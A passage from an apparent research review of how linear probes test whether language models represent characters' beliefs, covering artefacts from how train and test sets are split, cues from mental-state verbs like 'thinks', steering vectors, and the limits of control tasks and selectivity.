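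Randomly splitting a balanced dataset can lower a probe's test accuracy to below 50%. Suppose 200 of 400 items are true, and a random split puts 165 of the true ones among the 320 training items. Only 35 of the 80 test items are then true. If the activations contain no useful information, the probe can only learn that "true" is the more common label, so it will label every test item true and score 44%.

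Neuroscientists have seen similar results when decoding brain activity. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) showed that linear classifiers can score considerably below chance under cross-validation when samples are small and effects are weak. A blog post about the paper, *Classification based hypothesis testing* (2016), explains that removing the test items shifts the average of the remaining items away from them, and gives an example in which the classifier gets only one of eight test items right. The shift matters little when the classes are very different but can have a strong effect when they are similar, as the protagonist classes presumably are in a model's early layers.

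The same problem came up in the LessWrong discussion, where some probes had also scored below 50%. If half of the statements about India are true and a random split puts most of the true ones in the training set, a probe may learn that statements about India are true and misclassify those in the test set, most of which are false.

BigToM could produce a much stronger version of this effect, because its labels are balanced within each story. Changing either $s$ or $b$ reverses the protagonist label, so the two items most similar to any given item always have the opposite label. Suppose the training set contains three of Noor's items, and the test set contains the one in which she doesn't see the swap and the statement names oat milk. Suppose also that each cue shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the value of the other cue, as it would in a layer that hadn't combined them. The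 probe's score for the missing item is then fixed by its scores for the other three:

$$f(\text{not see, oat}) = f(\text{see, oat}) + f(\text{not see, almond}) - f(\text{see, almond})$$

If the probe has learned the three training items, the first two scores on the right are negative and the third is positive. The result must then be negative, so the probe labels the statement false, although it is true according to Noor. The same argument applies whichever item is missing, so the better the probe fits the training items, the more reliably it gets the missing one wrong.

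The oracle label doesn't have this problem. If the probe scores true items at +1 and false items at −1, the right-hand side is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which is correct. This fits with oracle accuracy rising quickly in the early layers while protagonist accuracy dips.

The explanation only works if versions of the same story were divided between the probes' training and test data. Zhu and colleagues kept the stories from the benchmark's test set out of the probing data, but neither group reports whether the remaining items were split by story or individually. Retraining the probes with whole stories held out would test the explanation. If accuracy in the early layers rose to about 50%, the split was the cause. Probes score at chance after fewer than ten iterations, but this doesn't settle the question, because a probe that had barely begun to fit the training items wouldn't have learned the misleading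 pattern either.

If the versions were split between the training and test sets, the near copies in training would tend to lower a linear probe's score on the protagonist label, although near copies usually inflate accuracy. Mistral's 78% could then be an underestimate, so the split would not only weaken the case that models represent beliefs.

The apparent effect of model size would be less certain. Bortoletto and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the best protagonist accuracy of each Pythia base model, and the smallest models appear to score far below 50% even in their best layer. Part of the rise in accuracy with model size may come from the artefact fading rather than from better representations of beliefs.

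## What mental-state verbs do to models and probes

A story about beliefs usually contains verbs such as "thinks", "knows" or "realises", and these can also reveal a label. "Ed knows the keys are in the study" can be true only if the keys are in the study, while "Ed thinks the keys are in the study" can be true wherever they are. Linguists call a verb factive if it implies that the clause after it is true, and non-factive otherwise. Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stańczak (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, define the difference using possible worlds. Ed knows something if it is true in every world that his information can't distinguish from the actual one. These worlds include the actual one, so whatever he knows is true. He believes something if it is true in every world compatible with his beliefs, which may not include the actual one.

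Listeners tend to infer more from "thinks" than it literally means. A speaker who knew that the keys were in the study, and that Ed had seen them there, would normally say "Ed knows the keys are in the study". Saying "Ed thinks the keys are in the study" therefore weakly suggests that they are somewhere else, an inference linguists call an anti-presupposition. The inference is weak because the speaker may not know where the keys are. The speaker can also cancel it by adding "and he's right".

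If writers mostly use "thinks" when somebody is wrong or might be, a language model could learn to treat the word as a cue for false belief without understanding any particular story. To complete the sentence "Ed thinks the keys are in the", a model could work out where the keys are and name the other place, regardless of what Ed saw. It would then infer the mismatch between belief and reality, the $d$ of the photograph comparison, from the verb instead of the events.

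### How "thinks" changes the answers

Three studies from 2026 looked for this effect using the same 192 short stories, which independently vary what a character saw and how the last sentence is worded. In one story, Ed puts his keys in the hall, then Seana moves them to the study, and Ed either sees this or doesn't. The last sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "hall" and "study". The right answer depends on whether Ed saw the move, not on which ending is used.

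In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families. In 14 of them (34%), the model's probabilities depended significantly on what the character saw, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% over all the models and reached 74.5% in the best ones, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one story.

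"Thinks" made most models more likely to name the original location, and the effect was stronger in larger models. People showed the same bias, with odds of naming the original location nearly three times as high for "thinks" as for the action wording. This effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. But what the character saw influenced people more than it influenced any of the 41 models.

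Trott and colleagues conclude that a learner could in principle pick up the human bias about "thinks" from patterns in text, but that these patterns don't account for people's sensitivity to what a character saw. They suggest the bias is easier to learn because it belongs to a single word. To learn it, a model needs to have read "X thinks P" in many contexts where P was doubtful or false, and to have some idea of how likely P is. To keep track of what a character saw, it may have to represent the whole situation.

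This shows only that people could have learned the bias from text. It is also unclear which of the two wordings causes the difference, or whether both do, because the stories include no third wording as a baseline and none that uses "knows". "Goes to get the keys from the" may favour the current location, since one can only get keys from a place where they are.

### The crossover

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models and found that using "thinks" instead of the action wording improved accuracy on false-belief stories and reduced it on true-belief stories. They estimate this interaction at 2.07 log-odds, with a 95% credible interval of 1.70 to 2.46. Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Since $e^{2.07}$ is about 7.9, switching from "thinks"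 to the action wording multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor about eight times as large on true-belief stories as on false-belief ones.

This pattern would appear if "thinks" simply made models more likely to name the original location in every story, which helps when that is the right answer and hurts when it isn't. To show this more clearly, the table below converts the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, into how often each model named the original location. Each percentage is based on 48 stories, and a perfect reader would score 100% in the first column of percentages and 0% in the second.

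| OLMo 2 model | Final wording | Named original location, character missed the move | Named original location, character saw the move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | action | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 1B | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 7B | action | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 13B | action | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32B | action | 83% | 25% | 58 |
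| 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

"Thinks" makes every model name the original location more often in both kinds of story. The 13B model's 94% on false-belief stories would look excellent by itself, but the model also names the original location in 81% of the stories where the character watched the move. It distinguishes the two kinds of story much better with the action wording, although its false-belief accuracy is then only 54%.

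The 7B model shows the opposite. With the action wording, it almost always names the current location, so what the character saw can make little difference. With "thinks", its answers are closer to an even split, and what the character saw makes a difference of 25 points. So the verb may only shift the balance between the two answers, which can hide or reveal a sensitivity to the story that the model has anyway.

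Kouwenhoven and colleagues also argue that the crossover doesn't rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, since learned associations could help or interfere with such reasoning. Instruction tuning weakened the crossover somewhat. Further training for reasoning strengthened it, mainly by making models worse at false-belief stories without "thinks".

### When the bias appears in training

The figures in the table come from the end of pre-training, before the models learned to follow instructions, so the verb effect must come from pre-training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data and found no copies of the test stories. They suspect the model has learned stereotyped responses to mental-state words, perhaps partly from the many published variants of the Sally-Anne story. Testing this would require training a model on text without such stories.

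Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 and Pythia models through training. Pythia models of every size, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed close to chance. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, trained on 4 to 5 trillion, improved late in pre-training. Near the end of pre-training, the 13B model suddenly got better at false-belief stories with the action wording and worse at true-belief stories with "thinks". A growing preference for the original location would produce this pattern, whereas a better understanding of beliefs should have raised both scores.

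They also asked about the character who moved the object. In one story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge, so she must know it is there. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage. The only other model to make this error was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters. OLMo 2 13B was also more likely to choose the garage when the other character, David, had missed the move, although the sentence was about Marta.

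The same model was fairly good at completing sentences about where an object was at the start and end of a story and about who had moved it, so the error doesn't come from losing track of the wine. It was bad at naming the character who had first put the object in place, and tended to name the mover instead. Rivière and colleagues describe its representation of the situation as incoherent in some respects. Marta's case is useful for testing a probe because her belief is true in every version of the story. A false-belief probe that responded to "Marta thinks" would be responding to the verb or to David.

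### Other verbs and other tasks

The keys and wine examples cover only one mental-state verb. Kozachenko and colleagues studied a wider range of verbs in 2,860 stories from ToMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers beliefs, emotions, intentions, desires, knowledge and indirect speech. They annotated the stories by hand and tested six models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Knowledge verbs raised accuracy by 4–10%, and contrast markers such as "but actually" lowered it by 5–9%.

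The effect of contrast markers is surprising if models use any available hint of a false belief, because "but actually" signals that belief and reality differ. The marker may help a reader notice the mismatch without helping with the harder task of deciding whether the question is about the belief or reality. The stories with and without a marker also differ in other ways, so the markers may not cause the effect. Kozachenko and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational.

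They also found that accuracy was highest, at 74–95%, on the stories they classed as most complex, and only 51–77% on the low-complexity ones. But their measure of complexity counts explicit attributions of mental states, so a "complex" story may spell out who thinks what and leave less for the reader to infer than a "simpler" one. The correlation between accuracy and the density of state verbs such as "think" and "want" also varied by model. It was 0.48 for the smallest and close to zero for the two largest, compared with −0.22 for people.

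Accuracy can vary even among non-factive expressions. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on statements like "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, but models often do worse when X is false. Across 12 expressions, including "am certain" and "was told", the difference ranged from 50 points higher accuracy on true claims to 14 points higher on false ones. This task concerns the user's own beliefs and involves no story, but it shows that results with "thinks" may not hold for "believes" or "is certain".

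### The "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues next looked for the verb effect in the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that told the same story and ended with different wordings. At the last token, they subtracted the activations for the action wording from those for "thinks" and called the result a think vector. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this vector as it read a story. The stories come from 12 scenarios, and the vector used on each scenario was built from the other 11, so it couldn't contain the answer. Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12, where it had these effects on accuracy:

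| Story | Final wording | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | action | higher | lower |
| False belief | "thinks" | lower | lower |
| True belief | action | lower | higher |
| True belief | "thinks" | little change | higher |

Almost all of these results are consistent with a vector that pushes answers towards the original location when added and away from it when subtracted. The exception is that adding it to false-belief stories that already contain "thinks" also lowers accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that repeating the same information may be disruptive.

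The name "think vector" is slightly too specific, because the vector also contains differences in grammar and preposition between the paired prompts. They write that the prompts differ only in whether they state the character's attitude, but "Ed thinks the keys are in the" describes where the keys are, while "Ed goes to get the keys from the" describes where Ed is fetching them from. Pairing "Ed thinks the keys are in the" with "Ed knows the keys are in the" would isolate the verb better. They also don't compare the vector with a random one of the same length, which Zhu and colleagues did for their directions.

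The experiment nevertheless weakens an argument for the first view. Ed saw the same events in both prompts of a pair, so the vector can't come from a difference in what he had reason to believe. Yet adding it to stories with the action wording raises accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones, just as steering DeepSeek along the joint direction does. That pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents beliefs. Mistral's result is harder to explain this way, because steering also increased the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

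### How a belief direction can be a verb direction

A probe can learn the verb if its training texts use the verb unevenly. Suppose that "thinks" appears in a proportion $q_F$ of the false-belief texts and a smaller proportion $q_T$ of the true-belief texts, and that there are equally many of each. A probe that labels a text "false belief" whenever it contains "thinks" has an accuracy of

$$\frac{q_F + (1 - q_T)}{2}.$$

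If a mental-state verb appears in 80% of the examples in one class and 30% of those in the other, and the classes are the same size, a probe that detects only the verb can reach 75% accuracy without learning anything about anyone's belief. A test set with the same imbalance would hide the problem.

Some datasets don't have this weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' items, the only mental-state verb that varies is "sees", which can't predict the protagonist label by itself. Bortoletto and colleagues' example prompts include "Noor believes", but a probe can't use a verb that appears in every item to distinguish true items from false ones.

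Probes that separate whole categories of text, such as Jamali and colleagues' probe for false-belief trials, are more vulnerable to surface cues. Steele and colleagues' probe for telling belief clauses from reality clauses is also more vulnerable, because the two kinds of clause introduce the colour with different words.

*Agentic Large Language Models* compares the two decoded perspectives to the distinction between self and other, in which the model represents somebody else's belief as different from its own. But a direction learned from data with unevenly distributed mental-state verbs might only distinguish claims the narrator vouches for from claims the narrator attributes to somebody.

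Researchers could check whether a probe relies on mental-state verbs by training it on one kind of wording and testing it on another. For example, stories about Ed looking for his keys could have two kinds of ending. In the verb version, the last sentence is "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" if he is wrong and "Ed knows the keys are in the study" if he is right. In the behaviour version, which has no mental-state verbs, he walks to the hall or the study and starts looking. A probe trained on the verb version could classify every story correctly by detecting "thinks", but it would then be at chance on the behaviour version. A probe trained on the behaviour version can't have learned the verb, so good results on the verb version would be evidence that it detects something both versions share.

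The test set should also include stories in which the verb predicts the wrong label. If Ed watches Seana move the keys to the study and the story ends "Ed thinks the keys are in the study", his belief is true, but a probe that relies on the verb will classify it as false. On a set of only such stories, that probe would do worse than chance.

Even these tests wouldn't separate the first view from the third, because both endings mention a place that either matches the keys' location or doesn't. A probe that detects this mismatch would pass them whether or not the model represents Ed's mind.

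Poor accuracy in such a test is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose that changing the wording adds the same vector $v$ to every activation $x$. The probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + v) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot v.$$

Every score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot v$. If this shift is large, all the stories land on one side of the boundary and accuracy falls to 50%, although the probe may still give each false-belief story a higher score than its true-belief counterpart. Researchers should therefore check how the probe ranks the stories as well as how many it classifies correctly. The shift also measures how strongly the belief probe responds to the change of wording. Anyone with the think vector and a belief probe for the same layer of OLMo 2 could calculate it, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't train such a probe.

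### "Wants", "tries" and other signs of intention

Probes for intentions, goals and desires face the same problem with different words. "Wants", "plans", "intends" and "tries" state the label outright. "Tries" usually also suggests failure, since people rarely say that somebody who opened a door tried to open it. "Wants" similarly suggests that the person doesn't yet have the thing. These verbs could therefore predict how a story ends as well as the character's goal.

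Purpose clauses are a less conspicuous cue. In "Lena moved the ladder to reach the roof," the "to" clause gives her reason for moving it, which "Lena moved the ladder and reached the roof" leaves out. In a dataset of deliberate and accidental acts, a probe could learn to detect "to" followed by a verb. It could also rely on the outcome. If most of the accidents end with something broken or spilled and most of the deliberate acts end well, a probe that detects good and bad endings will appear to detect intention. To rule this out, the dataset needs deliberate acts that end badly and accidents that end well.

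BigToM avoids some of this when researchers use it to study beliefs, because Noor's desire is the same in every version of her story. Changing the probe's label from belief to desire would remove that protection. *On Emergent Social World Models* illustrates the risk, because it compares stories about beliefs and desires with control stories to find the parts of a model involved in theory of mind. Its example desire item asks what a football coach "wanted", while its example control items, about an outdated bus timetable, a woman's raincoat and a frozen bottle of soda, contain no such verb. In this comparison, a unit that responds to the word "wanted" would look the same as one that responds to desires.

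The controls in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) are much closer to what is needed, though the paper studies what a user wants from a request, not what a character wants in a story. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish, for example, requests for an evaluation from requests for recognition, and tested them on phrasings that weren't in the training data. They recorded the activation in a closing passage that was identical for both requests, so the probes couldn't rely on the local wording. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, on the same splits. The probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the bag-of-words classifier was at chance.

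They then checked whether the probe was detecting the presence of an instruction, since requests for an evaluation included one, such as "be blunt", and requests for recognition didn't. When both kinds of request contained an instruction and only its content differed, the probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for the bag of words. However, a language model represents "blunt" and "frank" as similar in meaning, which a bag-of-words classifier doesn't. The probe may therefore be detecting a group of synonyms, which goes beyond matching individual words but doesn't require a representation of what somebody is trying to achieve.

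Other controls test whether a probe is solving the task itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict a language model's moves in a navigation task. A two-layer probe predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the task, and four-layer probes did no better. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes weren't solving the navigation task themselves. But varying a probe's size doesn't test whether it relies on wording, and the next move may have appeared in the model's written reasoning.

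### When using the verb is reasonable

Defenders of the first view can reply that mental-state verbs carry real information about minds. A reader who ignored "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" would miss the clearest evidence in the story. The anti-presupposition is also part of ordinary language, and people are about as sensitive to it as the average model. If a probe's direction reflects it, the direction reflects something competent readers know about how people talk about beliefs. Removing every mental-state verb would leave texts unlike most of what people write about one another.

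This is right but incomplete, because the verb provides two kinds of information. The verb and the clause after it describe what Ed believes, while the verb alone gives a hint about whether the narrator agrees with him. That hint is useful if the story leaves out whether Ed saw the keys being moved. But if he watched Seana carry them to the study in the story, the hint adds nothing, and a reader who still expects him to think they are in the hall is mistaken.

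People seem to treat the verb as a similarly weak hint, since their answers shift a little with it but depend much more on what the character saw. OLMo 2 13B relies on the verb far too much: "thinks" makes it name the original location even for Marta, who moved the wine herself. A probe that responds to "thinks" can still be a belief probe, as long as that response becomes weak when the story makes clear what the character knows.

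## What control tasks and selectivity can rule out

When a probe might be relying on a verb or a template, researchers need to know how much of its accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe. They often use a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measure its accuracy. The way they assign those labels determines what the control task can rule out. The largest study of belief probes used a control that would have given the same result whether its probes had detected beliefs or surface cues.

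### Random labels that follow a rule

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes for grammar. A probe may predict a word's part of speech from its activation because the model represents parts of speech, or because the activation only identifies the word and the probe has learned each word's usual tag.

To measure how well a probe could do this, they gave every distinct word a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed. If "ladder" drew the tag for adverbs, every "ladder" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, but they follow a rule that a probe can memorise and apply to new sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

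$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder without reducing accuracy on the real task, though even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

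No probe can know the random tag of a word that was missing from its training text. If a share $r$ of the test items have a label that the rule had already assigned in training, and guessing gives accuracy $c$ on the rest, the highest expected accuracy on the control task is

$$r + (1 - r)\,c.$$

In ordinary text $r$ is close to 1, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe that memorized each word's control label could therefore score well on the control task, so a low score is evidence that the probe did not memorize the labels.

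Low control accuracy still doesn't rule out every shortcut. It shows that the probe struggles to memorise arbitrary tags for thousands of words, but the same probe could easily learn to detect one phrase, such as "without his knowledge", which may be all it needs to classify false-belief stories.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that selectivity, which is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself, also depends on the activations. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that turns the task into text and has GPT-2 predict the tag, guided by a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens. They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

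| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Network with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

An untrained model has learned nothing about grammar, so if a method scores well on it, the score must come from the method rather than the model. Prompting is the best of the three methods by this standard because it scores only 13.1% on the untrained model, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, but it is the worst by selectivity.

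Control accuracy dropped for all three methods when GPT-2's weights were random, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. Presumably, training makes it easier to tell from an activation which word the model has read. The comparison is less damaging to selectivity than it first appears, because prompting's low score with random weights may not mean that it learns little by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix may not work in such a network. But the two ordinary probes also lost accuracy on the random tags, and that explanation doesn't apply to them.

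A difference in selectivity between layers or models can come from the real task or the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but considerably more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer may represent grammar better, or it may make individual words harder to identify. Similarly, if a belief probe were more selective on a larger language model, one would have to check whether the real score had gone up or the control score had gone down.

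### Permuted labels

Bortoletto and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their control, but they built it differently. They shuffled the protagonist labels across all the items, so that each item's label was unrelated to its story, and trained and tested probes on the result. These probes scored at chance for every model. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes trained on the real labels, which reached about 80% for Llama-2-13B, capture structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations.

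The conclusion doesn't follow. Each item's shuffled label is drawn separately, so the training set provides no information about a new item's label. In the formula above, $r$ is therefore 0 and the highest expected accuracy is $c$, or 50%. This holds for any probe on any activations, including one that uses only the word "not".

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the wording of Noor's story as well as to what she believes. Suppose the family whose dog barked at whoever came in by the front door had written "friend" or "stranger" on slips of paper and handed them out at random. The dog's barking would have matched the slips about half the time, whether it recognised faces or doors.

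In this setting, selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus 50 points, so it adds no information. Bortoletto and colleagues report that the Llama probes are generally selective and that Pythia's accuracy is too low for selectivity, which only means that the Llama probes did better than chance and the Pythia probes did not do much better than chance.

They also write that high-dimensional probes can't learn random labels. This is true for new items but not for the training set. A linear probe with more weights than training items can usually reproduce any labels it is trained on, and Llama-2-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, while all of BigToM has 5,000 items. The probe fails on held-out items because random labels don't generalise, and a probe with ten weights would fail for the same reason.

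It is easy to misread high selectivity as ruling out correlated features. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, omitting the requirement that the labels follow a fixed rule. They say high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a few paragraphs earlier they warn that a probe can succeed by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the property, and a control with shuffled labels can't rule that out.

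The shuffled labels rule out some mistakes. If a bug had put the same items, with the same labels, in both the training and the test set, $r$ would have been above 0 and the control could have exceeded 50%. Shuffling many times also shows how high accuracy can go by luck, which helps when researchers report the best layer out of 80, if they also pick the best layer for each shuffle. So the real labels and the activations are related by more than chance, but the relation could come from the mental state or from a cue.

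### Principal components

Bortoletto and colleagues' other control reduced the number of weights in the probe. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They trained new probes on only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these components. In general, they recovered most of the accuracy with far fewer components than the full activation has. They take this as further evidence against spurious patterns, and suggest that the models represent beliefs in a small subspace.

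A probe with 100 weights can memorise much less than one with 8,192, so this result makes it less likely that the probe exploited thousands of tiny quirks in the training items. But the probe could still use a single surface cue that has a large effect on the activation. Suppose half the stories contain "sees" and half contain "does not see", and that one phrase shifts the activation by a vector $m$ and the other by $-m$. This adds $\lVert m \rVert^2$ to the variance along $m$, so if the shift is large, it will tend to appear among the leading components.

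Likewise, the leading components can include the combination of cues that a probe needs for the protagonist label if the model computes that combination strongly, for whatever reason.

The test can also miss a real representation of beliefs. Principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the directions of greatest variance, which in a set of stories about coffee, flour and oysters may well reflect the topic. The representation of beliefs could vary too little to appear in the first 100 components, the only ones the probe uses.

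### Controls for stories

Hewitt and Liang's method assigns labels to words, so researchers who want to adapt it to stories have to decide what to label instead. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used a control task for parts of speech but considered the method inapplicable to sentence-level tasks for this reason. For news topics, they instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained network.

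The rule a probe learns can depend on position instead of words, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models reason step by step, then copied the activation at one token of the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each activation by whether copying it made the model answer correctly, and their probe predicted this label. But activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only an activation's position.

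Two controls measure how well a probe can do using position alone. The origin control gives every position a fixed random label, so a probe can learn it only by recognising positions. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate. A probe can then do better than chance only by predicting that rate.

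The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

A probe can learn arbitrary labels to some extent from the position information in the activations, but on average position alone predicts little about the real labels. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, LLaMA's probe scored an above-average 0.879 and the within-position control scored about 0.70, so a good part of this seemingly strong result can be obtained from position. The controls also test only for position, so a probe might still be detecting something else, such as whether the model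 has already written down the answer.

For belief probes, the unit could be a story, a template, a verb or a position in the text:

| Every item shares a random label with others that have the same… | What a probe must recognise to beat chance |
|---|---|
| Story | Which story it is, for example that an item is about Noor |
| Template | The sentence pattern, such as "X leaves, Y moves the object, X returns" |
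| Verb | Whether the text uses "thinks", "knows", "notices" or another verb |
| Position | Where the text mentions the relevant object or location |

The story control tests whether the train-test split holds out whole stories. If the split does, $r$ is 0 and the probe should be at chance. If the probe isn't at chance, versions of the same story are in both the training and test sets. The shuffled-label control can't detect this, because it gives Noor's four items separate random labels. For BigToM, a story control would help show whether the probes' training and test sets shared stories. Shared stories could explain the below-chance accuracy in early layers.

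The other three controls instead need every template or verb in the test set to appear in the training set too. Otherwise, the probe can't apply what it has memorised.

Control tasks also need many templates or verbs, and the coffee shop story has only four combinations of cues. There are six ways to label two of the four combinations true and two false. Two of those six are the protagonist label and its reverse, so a third of the balanced random rules would be the real task.

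Shuffling the real labels within each combination of cues doesn't work either. Every item in which Noor doesn't see the swap and the statement names oat milk has the label "true", so shuffling the labels among those items changes nothing. The control accuracy would equal the real accuracy, so selectivity would be zero even for a probe that had found a perfect representation of Noor's belief. No control built on these four kinds of item can separate the belief from the combination of cues, because the cues together determine the label.

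### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a dataset contains true-belief and false-belief stories written from 40 templates, with hundreds of stories per template. A linear probe has an accuracy of 0.82 on the real labels, 0.50 when the labels are shuffled across all the stories, and 0.78 when each template has a fixed random label.

Selectivity is 0.32 against the shuffled labels, which looks good, but 0.04 against the template labels. With 160 test stories, a difference of 0.04 between two separate accuracies is no larger than its standard error. Another draw of random labels could easily change it, so a researcher would need to average over many draws.

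A selectivity of 0.04 also doesn't mean that templates account for all but 4 points of the probe's accuracy. The 0.78 shows that a probe can recognise the templates, but whether this helps with the real task depends on how well the templates predict the real labels, as the following two versions of the dataset show.

| Labels (invented results) | 95% of each template's stories have the same real label | Half of each template's stories have each real label |
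|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled across all stories | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One random label for each template | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Real, shuffled within each template | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.75 comes from assuming that the probe gives a template the right label 78% of the time and that this label fits 95% of the template's stories, so $0.78 \times 0.95 + 0.22 \times 0.05 \approx 0.75$. The actual figure could be higher, because templates with the same real label probably resemble one another, which makes them easier to group than templates grouped at random.

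In the first version, a probe that only recognised templates would do nearly as well as the real one. In the second, recognising the template doesn't help, so the accuracy of 0.82 must come from something else, even though selectivity is low. The random labels measure whether the probe could learn to recognise templates, and shuffling within templates measures how much doing so would improve its accuracy. Researchers need both figures, but even then the probe may depend on a cue that varies within a template, such as the verb.

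### Baselines that use less of the model

Selectivity starts from the activations and changes the labels. Other checks keep the real labels and give the classifier less to work with.

The easiest baseline to run is a classifier trained on word counts from the text, without a language model. If it matches the probe, the vocabulary is enough to predict the label, though the probe may be using something else. If it scores at chance, the vocabulary alone isn't enough, but word order or a combination of words might be. A linear classifier on word counts has to score at chance on Noor's protagonist label for the same reason as a linear probe with separate cues. Adding pairs of words wouldn't help much, because what the classifier learns from "not" paired with "oat" doesn't carry over to a story about flour. A better baseline would use hand-coded features, such as whether the statement matches the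 last state mentioned, along with the products of those features.

A similar check is to probe the embedding layer, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on its neighbours. Belief probes usually use the last token, which is the same full stop in most items, so its embedding can't distinguish those items. The baseline is then low because its input contains no information about the story. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens fixes this and gives a baseline much like a word count that treats related words as similar.

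An untrained copy of the model is a stricter control, because its attention heads mix information from different words, though at random. Li and colleagues' logistic regression scored 38.8% on untrained GPT-2, about three times what it would have scored by always guessing the most common tag, so these networks preserve a good deal of information about the text. However, beliefs aren't the only possible cause of a gap between the trained and untrained models, because training also teaches a model that "fails to notice" and "is unaware" resemble "does not see", which makes a cue easier for a probe to detect across stories. An untrained network can also outscore some layers of trained models. Aduah and Meyer found this on news topics in Luganda, a language with little training data, and couldn't explain it.

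### Holding the cue fixed

Researchers can also test a probe separately on stories with and without a cue. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of false-belief and true-belief stories, and "thinks" appears in 90% of the false-belief stories and 10% of the true-belief ones. A probe that detects only this word is 90% accurate overall. It is also 90% accurate on the stories that contain "thinks", because it labels them all false-belief and 90% of them are. Researchers can expose the problem by averaging the probe's accuracy on the true-belief stories in this group (0%) and the false-belief ones (100%), which gives 50%, the level expected from guessing.

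Zhu and colleagues hold the perception sentence fixed in this way by scoring true-belief and false-belief items separately. The method works only for cues someone has thought of, and each value of the cue must appear in stories with both labels. Holding several cues fixed at once may leave few stories, and holding Noor's two cues fixed would leave none with the opposite label.

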